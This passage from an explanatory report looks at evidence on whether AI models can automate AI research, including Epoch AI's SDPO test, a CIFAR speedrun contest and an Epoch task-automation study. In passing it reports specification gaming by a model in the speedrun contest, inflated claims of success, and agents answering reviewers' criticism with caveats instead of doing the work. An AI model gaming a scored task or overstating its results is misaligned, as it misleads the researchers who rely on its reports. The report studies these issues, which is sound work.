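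This fits the sceptics' view that models are much better at using recorded knowledge than at going beyond it, and it bears on Davidson's paradigm tax. In a further test, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and the model still did not match the original result. One paper did not make up for the lack of a large literature like the one models have on older techniques. Another, simpler explanation is that the models were bad at running and interpreting experiments, which would hurt them whether or not a literature existed.

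Another weakness of the test as a comparison with people is that SDPO is a success its inventors chose to publish, and nobody knows how many other human researchers with 3,000 chip-hours would have found anything as good. The test also covers only one technique. On the other hand, a shortage of chips probably did not limit the models, because 125 chips can supply 3,000 chip-hours in one day. A laboratory could run thousands of such attempts during a halt and would need only a few to succeed, if it could tell the successes from the inflated claims.

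Other tests had similar results, with some signs of improvement. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models compete at improving a training procedure without internet access, and found that no run produced a fundamentally new method. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, then kept to unpromising directions and responded to reviewers' criticism by adding caveats. However, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Fable added new ideas to the best known solution, while the older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings. The contest is scored automatically, and models improve fastest on problems of that kind.

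AI may be able to speed up research without inventing new methods. Anthropic has said that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, The Decoder reports. This work may explain how progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in pace while models were still failing Epoch AI's test. METR's investigation at Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's summary. A shortage of research data has therefore not yet stopped AI from speeding up research, though it may still stop AI from doing that research alone.

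Models have also made progress on work that leaves few public records. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average. In a smaller attempt that February, the models available had failed every task. From Reed's account, one would expect slower improvement on such work. But all of these tasks are done on a computer, where developers can collect examples and models can practice, so the result is weak evidence about jobs in factories or hospitals.
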